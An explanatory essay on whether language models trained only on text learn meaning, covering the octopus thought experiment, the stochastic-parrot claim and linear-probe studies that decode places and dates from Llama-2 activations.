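# Do decodable places and dates show that language models learn meaning from text?

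## What are form, meaning, grounding and a probe?

A language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text to predict which piece of text comes next. Linguists, philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether a program trained only on text can learn what words mean. In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) made an influential argument that it cannot in principle, however much text it is given. They supported this with a thought experiment about an octopus that listens in on telegraph messages.

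Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) reported a finding that seems to count against Bender and Koller. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, they gave the names of thousands of places to Llama-2, a family of language models from Meta, and recovered approximate latitudes and longitudes from the numbers that the models computed internally. They cited Bender and Koller in connection with the hypothesis that language models learn a mass of correlations but no coherent model of whatever produced the text. They thought their results favoured the rival hypothesis, but claimed only that the models have "basic ingredients of a world model". Having those ingredients is not obviously the same as having learned a meaning.

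Suppose a researcher types "Cairo" into a language model. The model turns the name into several thousand numbers, and a simple formula turns those numbers into an estimate close to 30 degrees north, which is about right. The model was trained only on text, which may well have included some coordinates. Has it learned what "Cairo" means? The estimate suggests that it has, but the accuracy could instead be due to the researcher, who supplied the formula. The answer depends on what "means" stands for and what exactly the formula does.

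### Form, meaning and reference

Bender and Koller use "form" for any observable realization of language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file, or movements of the tongue and lips. The written word "Cairo" and the sound of someone saying it are both form.

A communicative intent is what a speaker wants to convey or bring about by producing a form. For example, someone who says "Open the window!" wants the listener to open a particular window in the room they share. Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i) where e is an expression and i is a communicative intent that e can be used to evoke. Understanding, under this definition, means recovering i when given e.

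Standing meaning is what an expression means across its contexts of use, by the conventions of a language. Bender and Koller write it as a separate relation, C ⊆ E × S, between expressions and their standing meanings. Standing meaning can differ greatly from what a speaker intends, as in an example they take from the psycholinguist Herbert Clark, "The photographer asked me to do a Napoleon for the camera." By English convention, "Napoleon" names a French emperor, but the speaker means a pose with one hand inside the coat flap. A listener has to work that out from the standing meaning and the situation.

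Reference is the relation between a word or an internal state and the thing it is about. For example, the name "Barack Obama" refers to the man Barack Obama (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Reference*, 2003). Concepts, pictures and mental maps can refer too, so in the Cairo case one might ask whether the word the model prints refers to the city, or whether the numbers inside the model do. Expressions with the same reference can differ in standing meaning. "Cairo" and "the capital of Egypt" refer to the same city, but if Egypt moved its capital, only the name would still refer to Cairo.

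### Grounding, and two older arguments

Grounding is whatever connects words or internal states to things outside language. Researchers have used the word for several different connections, which Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) sort into five kinds in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. Referential grounding ties a representation to the thing it represents, as "Paris" is tied to Paris. Sensorimotor grounding links a word to perception and movement inside the same system, as "football" might be linked to the feel of kicking or the look of a pitch. In communicative grounding, two people in a conversation check that they have understood each other. Epistemic grounding is a link to stored information, such as the rules that the early medical program MYCIN looked up to diagnose blood infections. Relational grounding links words to other words, such as "bachelor" to "unmarried". These links stay inside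 language, so they do not on their own explain how any word comes to be about a city. Coelho Mollo and Millière take referential grounding to be the kind at issue for language models, and it is also at issue in the Cairo case.

The worry is older than language models. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and a set of English rules for matching Chinese symbols by their shapes. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules to produce answers that nobody could tell from a native speaker's. He still does not understand a word of Chinese. Searle wrote that he knows the English word "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, but in Chinese he knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". Some critics replied that the whole system of man, rules and paper understands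 Chinese even if the man does not. Searle answered that the man could memorize the rules and do everything in his head, and he would still not understand Chinese.

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked the related question of how the symbols in a computer could mean anything apart from the meanings people read into them. He compared the computer to someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads only to more Chinese. An adult who already speaks another language might just manage it, as code-breakers do, by using that language and experience of the world. Harnad thought it impossible for someone with no first language, whose position is closer to the computer's. He proposed attaching basic symbols, such as "horse", to detectors that pick out horses from sensory input.

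Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that Searle and Harnad had somewhat different concerns. Searle denied that running any kind of program is enough for understanding. Harnad asked only about the meaning of symbols in systems that manipulate them by explicit rules, and he hoped that neural networks would be part of the solution. Language models are neural networks, which compute with vectors (lists of numbers). That does not obviously help, because a vector that encodes how words occur together seems no more connected to Cairo than a dictionary entry is. Coelho Mollo and Millière call this the vector grounding problem and argue that language models can overcome it. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, starts from Searle and Harnad and allows that language models may have a derivative sort of reference, inherited from the people who wrote the text.

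### What a language model computes

Before training, software cuts the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. Suppose the text reads "The Nile flows through" and the next token is "Cairo". If the model gave "Cairo" a probability of 2%, the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine how it computes probabilities) so that "Cairo" would get a slightly higher probability in that context and other tokens slightly lower ones. The procedure then repeats this on other text. Llama-2's training covered about two trillion tokens.

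This is form-only training as long as the text isn't paired with images, actions, records of what the writers intended or other non-linguistic data. Fewer of today's systems fit that description. In a later post for the Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière observe that language models have become more multimodal and more often work inside systems that use tools. Bender and Koller did not deny that a learner could get at meaning from text plus something else, so only models trained on text alone test their argument.

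The model turns each token into a vector, which then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the vector, partly using information from earlier tokens. The numbers in the vector at a given layer are called activations. Unlike the model's parameters, which are fixed after training, activations depend on the input, so "Paris" produces different activations in "Texas has a town called Paris" and "France's capital is Paris". A model like Llama-2 processes text from left to right, so the activations for "New" in "New Orleans" contain no information from the tokens after it. This is why Gurnee and Tegmark saved the activations at the last token of each name, the first point at which the model has processed the whole name.

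Static embeddings are a simpler, older device that gives each word one fixed vector, learned from which words occur together. The vector is the same in every context, so the Paris in Texas and the Paris in France share one.

Both kinds of vector draw heavily on the idea that a word's meaning can be inferred from the contexts in which it appears, which Coelho Mollo and Millière trace to the linguists Zellig Harris and J. R. Firth in the 1950s. A simple version can be built by counting. Suppose that in some collection of text "Oslo" occurs near "snow" eight times, near "ferry" five times and near "desert" never, which gives the vector (8, 5, 0). "Helsinki" might have the vector (9, 6, 0) and "Cairo" (0, 1, 9). The vectors for Oslo and Helsinki point in almost the same direction, while the vector for Cairo points in a very different one. Training a language model to predict the next token encourages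 something similar, though the model doesn't keep such counts, because similar vectors will work for words that appear in similar contexts.

### How a linear probe works

A linear probe is a linear model that predicts labels, such as the latitudes of places, from a network's activations. A researcher supplies the labels and fits the probe to find out whether latitude can be read from the activations, because nobody can see it by looking at 8,192 of them.

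The researcher starts with a list of place names whose coordinates are known, runs each name through the language model, and saves the activations at one layer. These form a table A with a row for each name and a column for each activation. With 10,000 names and the largest Llama-2 model, A has 10,000 rows and 8,192 columns. A second table, Y, holds the labels, with a row for each name and columns for latitude and longitude.

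Next the researcher looks for a table of weights W such that multiplying A by W comes close to Y. Gurnee and Tegmark used ridge regression, which picks the W that makes the following sum as small as possible:

‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

The left-hand term is the total squared error of the predictions. The right-hand term is a penalty on large weights, and the number λ sets how heavily it counts. There is an exact solution:

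W = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY

Here Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns swapped, and I is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else.

To illustrate the formula, suppose each city's activations are a single number and the probe predicts only latitude. The number is −1 for Porto Alegre, 0 for Kampala and 2 for Oslo, whose latitudes are roughly −30, 0 and 60 (south is negative). AᵀA is then 1 + 0 + 4 = 5, and AᵀY is 30 + 0 + 120 = 150. With λ = 0 the weight is 150/5 = 30, and with λ = 1 it is 150/6 = 25. Now suppose New Orleans, which was not used in the fitting and has a latitude of about 30, has an activation of 1. The probe predicts a latitude of 30 with the first weight and 25 with the second.

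In this toy case the penalty only makes the fit worse, because the three cities lie exactly on a line. But a probe with thousands of weights for each coordinate can memorize much of its training list by fitting chance patterns in the activations, and the penalty limits this. Gurnee and Tegmark chose λ by cross-validation, which means trying several values and keeping the one that best predicts training items temporarily set aside.

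The danger of memorizing is also why the test has to use names that the researcher left out of the fitting altogether. If the probe predicts those well, the coordinates are decodable from the activations. The usual score is R², which compares the probe's squared errors with the errors one would make by giving every city the average latitude of the test cities:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances from the average)

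Here are four left-out cities with rounded latitudes and invented predictions. The average of the true latitudes is 15.

| City | True latitude | Predicted latitude | Squared error | Squared distance from average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Durban | −30 | −15 | 225 | 2,025 |
| Quito | 0 | 10 | 100 | 225 |
| Cairo | 30 | 20 | 100 | 225 |
| Helsinki | 60 | 55 | 25 | 2,025 |
| Sum | | | 450 | 4,500 |

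R² is 1 − 450/4,500 = 0.90. A perfect probe would score 1, a probe no better than always guessing the average scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. Even with an R² of 0.90, these predictions miss by 10 degrees on average, or about 1,100 kilometres. The score is high only because the cities are so far apart. If the cities were all in France, misses of the same size would put R² far below zero.

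A good score on left-out names shows that the information is available in the activations but, as Gurnee and Tegmark warn, not that the model uses it. The model has no access to W or the labels. Perhaps its later layers use only simpler features, such as whether a place is in Egypt or has a desert climate, and the probe adds these up into a latitude. A poor score doesn't show that the information is absent, since it might be at another layer or in a form that no linear formula can extract.

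To find out whether a model uses the information a probe decodes, a researcher has to change the activations and see whether the model's output changes. Suppose the researcher shifted the activations for "Cairo" until the probe gave the latitude of Oslo, and the model still completed sentences about Cairo's winters exactly as before. The latitude would be decodable, but the model would not be using it, at least for that task.

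## What do the octopus test and the stochastic-parrot claim say?

Bender and Koller build their argument on M, the relation between expressions and communicative intents, and C, the relation between expressions and standing meanings. A speaker with an intent i picks an expression e whose standing meaning s suits it. The listener works out s from e by knowing the language, then works out i from s by considering the situation and what the speaker probably has in mind. Bender and Koller don't choose between linguists' theories of standing meaning, but they require that a standing meaning have an interpretation, such as a way of testing a sentence for truth against a model of the world. So C, like M, relates expressions to something outside language.

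The argument then has four steps:

1. Meaning, whether M or C, pairs expressions with something outside language.
2. A language model, which Bender and Koller define as a system trained only to predict strings, receives the expressions without the other half of each pair.
3. Expressions alone do not carry enough signal for a learner to work out the pairs.
4. Therefore a system trained only on form cannot learn meaning, however much form it gets.

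Step 3 needs its own defence, because a learner can sometimes work out things that are not explicit in its data. Someone who saw only a bakery's daily takings, with no dates, could probably discover that they follow a seven-day cycle, but could not learn from the figures that people call the quiet day Monday. Bender and Koller defend step 3 with three thought experiments and some research on how children learn to talk.

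### The octopus

In the best known of the thought experiments, two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and chat by telegraph through an underwater cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus called O taps the cable. O can't visit or see the islands and starts out knowing no English, but he is very good at detecting statistical patterns. Eventually he can predict with great accuracy how B will answer A. Then he gets lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A, pretending to be B.

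At first A only wants to chat about her day. Bender and Koller think O might manage this, because small talk is mainly social and a reply only has to fit what came before.

Next, A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building one and asks for suggestions. O can't build it because he doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refer to. But he has noticed that these words appear in similar contexts to "nail" and "mango", and that B often answered messages like this with "Cool idea, great job!", so he sends that reply. A may well be satisfied, but only because she assumes the reply comes from somebody who read her instructions and liked the idea.

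Finally, an angry bear chases A. She grabs a couple of sticks and asks how to make a weapon out of them. A useful answer would require connecting her words to actual sticks and bears, as well as some inventiveness. Bender and Koller expect O to fail here.

The octopus story resembles Searle's Chinese room, but Searle granted that the man in the room could give perfect answers. Bender and Koller doubt that a learner with access only to form could ever do so.

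Michael (2020), in *To Dissect an Octopus*, warns against reading the story as a test that a system passes or fails. In the online chat of the conference where Bender and Koller presented it, some researchers asked whether B might never have heard of bears either, or pointed out that people send vague replies too. Bender wrote in the same chat that the story's purpose was to show "what is missing in O's (and thus modern LM's) input".

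### A program and a photograph

O's trouble with the bear could come from a lack of ingenuity rather than ignorance of English. Bender and Koller therefore add two narrower cases in which that explanation is less plausible.

One concerns the programming language Java. The meaning of a Java program is easy to define as a function from its inputs to its outputs. Suppose a language model trains on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub but never sees a compiler or any record of a program being run. A researcher then gives it a program and asks for the output. The program might contain "7 % 3", which in Java gives the remainder when 7 is divided by 3. The model may have trained on a million programs containing the percent sign and learned exactly where the sign can appear, without any evidence that this expression equals 1.

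In the other case, a model trains on English text and a very large collection of photographs, with nothing to connect the two. The researcher shows the model a picture and asks how many of the dogs are jumping. Or the researcher tells the model that Kim saw the picture and said "What a cute dog!", and asks which part of the picture is cute.

Bender and Koller call both tests ridiculous and say that this is the point. Anybody who knows Java can run a simple program, and anybody who knows English can count jumping dogs, so it should be interesting that the tests seem unfair. They attribute the unfairness to what the training data leave out. It is harder to tell by reasoning alone whether the data really leave it out, and researchers have since run experiments close to both cases.

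Bender and Koller also cite studies suggesting that children don't learn a language just by hearing it, in response to a popular comparison between children and language models. Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it. Infants in English-speaking homes learned to tell Mandarin sounds apart after brief interactions with a Mandarin speaker, but not from Mandarin television or radio. Toddlers learned a word from a person who was attending to the same object as they were, but not from a voice behind a screen. These studies are good evidence about children but weaker evidence about what any learner could do in principle, since no child hears two trillion tokens of language and the octopus is assumed to be cleverer than any child.

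### What Bender and Koller concede

Bender and Koller accept that language models learn "some reflection of meaning", in the sense that grammar and similarity between words reflect meaning, and that this is very useful in practice. They also allow that language models might become important components of a system that does understand.

Bender and Koller think a system that also gets photographs matched to text, or records of where listeners looked during a conversation, could conceivably learn meaning to the extent that these data represent what speakers intended. They allow something similar for some text-only datasets, such as those in which people have marked a pair of sentences "entailed" if the first implies the second. They accept that one could see such a mark as a signal beyond form.

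Colleagues had objected to the Java case because the code on GitHub includes unit tests, short pieces of code that specify what a program should return for a given input. Bender and Koller agree that a learner could conceivably get the meaning of Java from these tests, but say its developer would first have to equip it to identify and interpret them, which would give it "partial grounding in addition to the form".

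Bender and Koller's argument is more vulnerable to evidence from machine translation. Researchers had begun to build translation systems from separate collections of text in two languages, with no translated pairs. Bender and Koller write that if these systems ever became as accurate as those trained on translated pairs, the result would seem to contradict their conclusion. They then suggest that accurate translation might not require understanding, which would avoid the contradiction.

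Bender and Koller discuss the objection that a network's internal representations might themselves be meanings, an idea close to the later work on probes. They reply that the representations capture semantic similarity, which is "only a weak reflection of actual meaning". In their terms, the representations can't be standing meanings, because they lack interpretations, and they can't be communicative intents, because they aren't enough to build a coconut catapult correctly.

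Bender and Koller's reply can also be applied to the activations from which a probe reads a latitude. Similarity might put Oslo near Helsinki, but a latitude of 60 degrees north is either true or false of Oslo, so it does seem to have an interpretation. However, the researcher supplies the labels and weights, so someone who accepts the reply can say that the researcher supplies the interpretation too. In either case, the part about intents still holds, because having the latitude of Oslo is not the same as wanting to tell somebody about Oslo. Bender and Koller themselves recommended probing tasks as a way to find out whether a system does well for the right reasons.

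### The stochastic parrot

A year later, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, asked what risks come with ever larger language models. Much of the paper concerns energy use, the cost of research and prejudice in text from the web. They introduce the phrase "stochastic parrot" when discussing why people take a model's output to be meaningful. They define a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, guided by probabilities for how the forms combine, "but without any reference to meaning". "Stochastic" means involving chance, and parrots have a reputation for repeating words they don't understand.

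Bender and Koller asked what a system could learn, while the parrot definition describes what a language model does when it produces text. Bender and colleagues add a bolder claim about what is inside the model, writing that its text is not grounded in communicative intent, "any model of the world", or a model of the reader's state of mind. Bender and Koller could accept that a language model contains a model of the world and still deny that this amounts to meaning. It is harder to accept that it contains a world model and keep the parrot definition unchanged.

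The reason Bender and colleagues give is that the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener, and that the machine can't do so. This is a fair reason to doubt that a language model has communicative intents, but a poor one for thinking that it has no model of the world. A patient reader could draw much of a railway network from its timetable without exchanging thoughts with anybody.

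"Stitching together" also suggests that a language model works by reusing stored pieces of text. Some systems come close to this, and Michael mentions one by Khandelwal and colleagues that explicitly retrieves its training data and predicts text better as a result. He thinks it is unclear whether a large model such as GPT-3 does something similar or quite different.

Many of the harms that worry Bender and colleagues do not depend on whether language models learn meaning from text. Israeli police once arrested a Palestinian man after translation software turned "good morning", which he had posted in Arabic on Facebook, into "attack them" in Hebrew. The danger was that the output was fluent and readers took it for what he had meant, which an accurate internal map of the Middle East would not have prevented.

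### Four claims

These two papers contain at least four claims, which people often conflate. A decoded map could be evidence against one claim without affecting the others.

The signal claim, step 3 of the argument, is that text lacks the information needed to learn meaning. Bender and Koller put it most directly when they write that, if the training data is only form, "there is not sufficient signal" to learn either M or C. Their clearest illustration is the Java case. Bender and colleagues repeat the claim, writing that the training data is only form and that language models therefore have no access to meaning.

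Bender and Koller also hold that a text-only learner's words are not connected to things, which is the reference claim. They make it when they say that O could not pick out what a word refers to if somebody laid a set of objects in front of him. This claim could be true even if the signal claim were false, since O might learn everything that text can convey about coconuts and still have no word that refers to one. It could also be false even if the signal claim were true, since on some theories O's words would refer to coconuts because A's and B's did, however little he had learned about them.

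The intent claim is that a text-only learner neither recovers other people's communicative intents nor has any of its own. The octopus story is mainly about recovering intents. Bender and Koller write that reconstructing them from forms alone is "hopeless" for a learner that cannot form and test hypotheses about them. The parrot paper is more about having intents. Bender and colleagues suggest that we can tell whether a system steered towards a certain style or topic has intents by asking whether the system, or the organisation that deploys it, is accountable for the truth of its output. If that is the test, no probe could settle the question, because accountability cannot be read from a model's activations.

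Finally, the performance claim is that a text-only learner will fail certain tasks that require meaning. Bender and Koller write that it "would fail a sufficiently sensitive test" because it can't connect its utterances to the world, but they don't specify the test. According to Michael, Koller agreed in the conference chat that unrestricted communication would eventually expose the learner, which is compatible with any number of successes before then.

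### How the performance claim has fared

Bender and Koller tried the bear emergency on GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. They told it that a bear was chasing them and that they had only sticks, and asked what to do. GPT-2 produced "You're not going to get away with this!" To give it a better chance, they rewrote the request as a scene in which a survivalist is about to offer advice. One of the five continuations recommended punching the bear and running to the store, and another suggested strapping the sticks to one's chest. They also had GPT-2 continue "Three plus five equals". Four of the five continuations gave a number, but none gave eight. Bender and Koller concluded that the sum was beyond GPT-2 and, they would argue, beyond "any pure LM".

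Michael objects that this was not quite a fair test of what GPT-2 had learned. The octopus had practised the task it was tested on, answering as B would, whereas GPT-2 had practised continuing web pages, and a page that opens with someone shouting about a bear may well continue with a joke. Predicting the next word also differs from saying what is true. For example, people write about black sheep more often than the number of black sheep would suggest, because white sheep are not worth mentioning.

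Later models contradicted the arithmetic prediction. Michael reports that when the blogger Gwern Branwen gave several of the prompts to GPT-3, GPT-2's successor, it got the sums right and, after some coaxing, gave reasonable-sounding advice about bears. Michael isn't much impressed by the advice, since GPT-3's training text almost certainly included official guidance on wildlife. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Occam’s Razor and Bender and Koller’s Octopus*, cites later work in which small language models learned to add integers. He thinks that Bender and Koller underestimated inductive biases, the built-in preferences that lead a learner towards some patterns over others. Bender and Koller treat memorizing infinitely many pairs of messages and replies as the alternative to learning meaning, but a learner that finds the rule for addition has done neither.

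Chatbots in 2026 easily handle sums like this one and give sensible advice about bears. But they are an imperfect test of the claim, because companies train them on people's ratings of their answers, and often on images, as well as on predicting text. In the February lecture *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of “AI”*, Bender (2026) still presents the octopus as a learner who picks up only "patterns in form".

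Sceptics have had good reasons to discount high scores. Bender and Koller cite a study by Niven and Kao of BERT, a language model from Google that did surprisingly well on a test of understanding arguments. BERT's score fell to chance when the researchers added negated versions of the test items, because it had been relying on words that happened to go with the right answers. Michael describes a 2015 panel on the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of language puzzles meant to require common sense. Someone asked what to conclude if a statistical system passed, and Leora Morgenstern, one of the challenge's proposers, replied "then the WSC is not the test we thought it was". She was right, as other researchers found flaws that made the puzzles easier than intended. But a sceptic who gave that answer every time a system passed a test could never learn from a success.

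### Does the definition decide the outcome?

Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation to something outside text. They say they made this working definition as general as they could, and they think any definition without a link to something other than language would ignore what people use language for. This is their reply to the concern that the definition alone may seem to rule out a system with only text learning meaning, which would make the thought experiments unnecessary.

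One can learn about something missing from the data if it leaves enough traces there, as in the example of the bakery's takings, so I would be wrong to blame the definition alone.

Michael makes the same point with hidden Markov models, statistical models that assume a series of unseen states produces the observations. A learner can often recover the states from the observations alone. Someone then only has to label each recovered state with what it stands for, which takes far less information than the rest of the model.

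He applies this to the octopus with an example about colour. Suppose O works out from the messages where every colour word lies on three scales: light to dark, warm to cool, and saturated to washed out. O still doesn't know what light or warm colours look like. He then follows the cable to the surface, where A shows him examples for the words at both ends of each scale. O can now use "lavender" correctly, although he has never been shown anything lavender. Michael thinks the only acceptable answer to where O learned what "lavender" means is "partly underwater, and partly on land".

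If that is right, the signal claim is too strong as Bender and Koller state it. They could still claim that text lacks some of the necessary information, and the dispute would then be about how much is missing. Bender moved some way towards this weaker claim in the conference chat, where she wrote that there is a lot of information in the patterns of language, and that a learner with a "toe hold" could in principle combine it with that structure "to get a long ways". Michael cautions that she may not have meant that the learner would understand much.

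The colour example works because Michael stipulates that O has got the scales right. Researchers have to find out by experiment whether real text puts colours, or cities, in the right arrangement. An accurate decoded map would suggest that O can learn a large share of meaning from text while underwater, though he would still have to surface to connect the words to things in the world.

### Is text only form?

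The other main objection is that ordinary text contains more than Bender and Koller's word "form" suggests. Michael returns to the unit tests on GitHub. A common sort of test has the word "assertEquals" followed by a function call and the value the function should return. The correct continuation of "assertEquals(square(4)," is 16, and to predict such values reliably, a language model has to do what the program does. Its developer doesn't need to give it a separate way to interpret tests, because ordinary training already rewards it for getting them right.

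Bender and Koller define form so that it includes bytes in a file. Unit tests are form under that definition, so some form does carry signal about what programs do. If they count unit tests as grounding instead, then the text companies train language models on, which includes unit tests, isn't pure form either, and the argument doesn't apply to those models. A web page that lists the coordinates of Cairo raises the same problem for their argument.

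The difficulty is greater for Java than for English, though. A program's inputs and outputs can appear in a text file, so the training data can contain both halves of a pair. A text file can also contain Cairo's latitude and any number of true sentences about Cairo, but these are all further expressions, not the city itself. Someone who holds the reference claim can therefore agree with everything Michael says about Java.

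Even with Java, a learner may not be able to learn everything by reading. Michael notes that programmers have habits in choosing which outputs to test and how. A model that sees only their choices might be unable to separate those habits from the rules of the language, whereas a learner that could run its own programs would soon learn the difference.

Guerzhoy is more optimistic and compares the octopus to an astronomer. Astronomers worked out how the planets move without being able to interfere with them, and Kepler used observations that Tycho Brahe had already collected. Several theories fitted the observations, including some with the Earth at the centre, but a preference for simpler theories can help choose between them. The octopus could likewise settle on the simplest theory of the world above the sea that explains the messages. Guerzhoy sees no clear reason why this would be impossible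 in principle.

The comparison counts against the signal claim, but astronomers could at least see the lights in the sky that their theories were about. Guerzhoy touches on this in a question for students, in which O uses the tides, which he can observe, to work out which words relate to tides. Guerzhoy calls this kind of shared observation "cheating" and asks whether constants such as π could play a similar role. That seems possible, since π is the same underwater, but it would help O with mathematical vocabulary long before it helped him with words for things like coconuts.

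### Bender's later statements

In 2023 Bender published an essay that puts the reader in the octopus's place. She asks people to think of a language they don't know, then to imagine themselves in the National Library of Thailand with unlimited time, where every book is entirely in Thai and has no pictures. Observational Epidemiology's *Trip to the library* (2025) reprints the passage and concludes that even an intelligent algorithm could not understand what it was saying. Bjarnason (2023), in *Thought experiment in the National Library of Thailand*, quotes her sentence about what a language model has to go on: "The only knowledge it has is knowledge of distribution of linguistic form." Because the reader in this version is a person, nobody can blame the difficulty on being an octopus or a machine. The thought experiment doesn't settle how much of Thai a reader with far more patience than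 any human could reconstruct.

In slides for another talk, Bender presents the library as an update to the octopus test and explains why she thinks O fails. In her view, a learner needs access to the outside world to learn the meaning relation, so that it can form hypotheses about communicative intents and test them. This requirement is stricter than having enough information in the data, and a learner that only observes could not meet it, even if its data included photographs.

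Bender puts even more weight on intents in her 2026 lecture. Under the heading "The meaning is not in the text", she shows a Japanese sentence and asks what it means and what a speaker means by uttering it. Knowing the language gives a listener the standing meaning, which she calls "only the first step". In her example, from earlier work with Alex Lascarides, someone wonders aloud whether to take an umbrella and asks if it is raining. A second person says yes. The first takes this as advice to bring the umbrella, and the second objects that they never said so. Both know what "yes" means, but they disagree about what the second person committed to by saying it.

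The slides imply that a language model that had recovered every standing meaning in English would still lack most of what it needs to understand people. They do not discuss world models or decoded maps.

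## What have probes read from language models about places and dates?

Gurnee and Tegmark tested whether language models trained on real text arrange places and dates correctly, as Michael assumed the octopus had done with colours. They wanted to take the question of world models "as literally as possible", so they tried to extract "an actual map of the world". Their experiment started the current dispute, and much of the later work tries to extend it or explain it away.

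### The names and the models

Gurnee and Tegmark assembled six lists of names, three of places and three of things with dates. The first list of places covers the world and includes cities, lakes, islands and well-known buildings from DBpedia, a database that draws on Wikipedia. They kept a place only if its Wikipedia article had at least 5,000 views over three years, since a model is unlikely to have learned much about places that few people look up. The second covers the United States, including its counties and zip codes, and the third covers New York City, including its schools, churches, bridges and public housing. The dated lists contain historical figures who died between 1000 BC and 2000 AD; songs, films and books from 1950 to 2020; and *New York Times* headlines from 2010 to 2020.

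About a quarter of the place names on the world list included a state or province, such as "Dallas County, Iowa". A probe on the last token would be working from the word "Iowa", so Gurnee and Tegmark changed the name to "Iowa's Dallas County". This only partly solves the problem, because the model has still processed "Iowa" by the time it reaches "County" and can carry the information forward. For songs and books, they put all of an artist's or author's works in either the fitting set or the test set, so that the probe couldn't date one Queen song from others it had been fitted on.

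Gurnee and Tegmark used the base versions of Llama-2, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and six models from a smaller family called Pythia, with between 160 million and 6.9 billion. A base model has not yet been trained to behave as a chatbot, so these models are a fair way to test what form-only training can do. They fitted a separate probe to each layer's activations at the last token of the name.

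### How accurate were the probes?

These are Llama-2's scores on names that Gurnee and Tegmark left out when fitting the probes. The probes used a layer 60% of the way through the model. The 7B and 70B models have 7 and 70 billion parameters.

| List | Names | What the probe predicts | Linear R², 7B | Linear R², 70B | Nonlinear R², 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 39,585 | Latitude and longitude | 0.881 | 0.911 | 0.926 |
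| USA | 29,997 | Latitude and longitude | 0.799 | 0.864 | 0.869 |
| New York City | 19,838 | Latitude and longitude | 0.219 | 0.359 | 0.312 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | Year of death | 0.785 | 0.835 | 0.839 |
| Artworks | 31,321 | Release date | 0.788 | 0.885 | 0.884 |
| Headlines | 28,389 | Publication date | 0.564 | 0.746 | 0.739 |

Even with an R² as high as 0.911 for the whole world, the resulting map is imprecise. If the longitudes of a set of places had a standard deviation of 60 degrees, a probe with that score would typically be off by about 18 degrees, or some 1,500 kilometres at the latitude of New York. Marcus, in *muddles about models*, complained that the map in the paper has dozens of cities in the Atlantic Ocean.

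The New York City score is much lower. Gurnee and Tegmark expected this, because few people have written about most of the buildings on the list. The largest model had its greatest relative advantage on this list, while on the world list the smallest Llama-2 model did nearly as well as the largest. Gurnee and Tegmark suggest that large enough models could eventually form detailed maps of individual cities.

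The Pythia models did much worse than Llama-2. Gurnee and Tegmark suspect this is because Pythia was trained on about 300 billion tokens, compared with two trillion for Llama-2.

In both families, accuracy rose smoothly over the first half of the layers and then levelled off. One likely reason is that many names span several tokens. The initial vector for "Angeles" contains nothing about "Los", so the model needs some layers to combine the two and add what it has learned about the city. Gurnee and Tegmark expect that the parts of the model that do this are the same as, or similar to, those other researchers have linked to recalling facts.

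The nonlinear probes in the last column are small neural networks with 256 units, which can fit curves as well as straight lines. They hardly improved on the linear probes and did worse on some lists. If the models stored latitude nonlinearly, a more flexible probe should have done clearly better. Gurnee and Tegmark take this as strong evidence that the models represent space and time linearly, "or at the very least" that a linear probe can decode them.

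Gurnee and Tegmark also tried putting different text in front of each name. Asking the model for the place's latitude and longitude made little or no difference to the scores. This suggests that the model retrieves a place's rough location whether or not it is asked to, which would be useful when it can't tell what will come next. Putting ten random tokens in front of the name lowered the scores surprisingly far, and writing the name in capitals lowered them less. Gurnee and Tegmark call the representations "fairly robust" to changes in the prompt, which seems right for sensible prompts but too strong for random tokens. For headlines, adding a full stop and probing it worked better than probing the last word, perhaps because the model summarizes the sentence there.

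### Could the probe have drawn the map itself?

Gurnee and Tegmark raise a serious worry about their own result. Suppose the model has a separate feature for each country, active only for places in that country. The model would then represent which country a place is in, but not where the countries are. A probe could still produce a map by giving the Egypt feature a weight of about 27 for latitude, the Norway feature about 61, and so on. It would put every Egyptian place in the middle of Egypt, but R² would be high because latitude varies more between countries than within them. The arrangement of the countries would come from the researcher's labels.

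To test whether the model had only separate features for each country, they used block holdouts. They fitted the probe on places in every country but one, then used it to predict the locations of places in the missing country. If the model had only separate country features, the probe could not locate places in a country it had never been fitted on. They repeated this for each country, and did the same with US states, New York boroughs, centuries, decades and years.

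Gurnee and Tegmark scored these tests by proximity error. Lisbon's score, for example, is the fraction of the probe's predictions for all the places that are closer to the real Lisbon than its prediction for Lisbon is. A perfect score is 0, and random predictions score 0.5. They prefer this to plain distance because an error of 500 kilometres matters far more on the East Coast of the United States than in Siberia.

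For Llama-2-70B, the average errors were:

| List | Block left out | Error with the block in the fitting | Error with the block left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | Country | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| USA | State | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| New York City | Borough | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Historical figures | Century | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Artworks | Decade | 0.105 | 0.122 |
| Headlines | Year | 0.182 | 0.200 |

When a country is left out of the probe's training data, the error for places in that country more than doubles, but the probe still does far better than random. This counts against the simplest version of the worry. Gurnee and Tegmark also plotted the probe's predictions for the missing countries, which were in the right direction relative to the rest of the world but not in the right position. They take this as "weak evidence" that the probe is extracting something the model has learned, but memorizing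 how to convert the model's coordinates into latitude and longitude.

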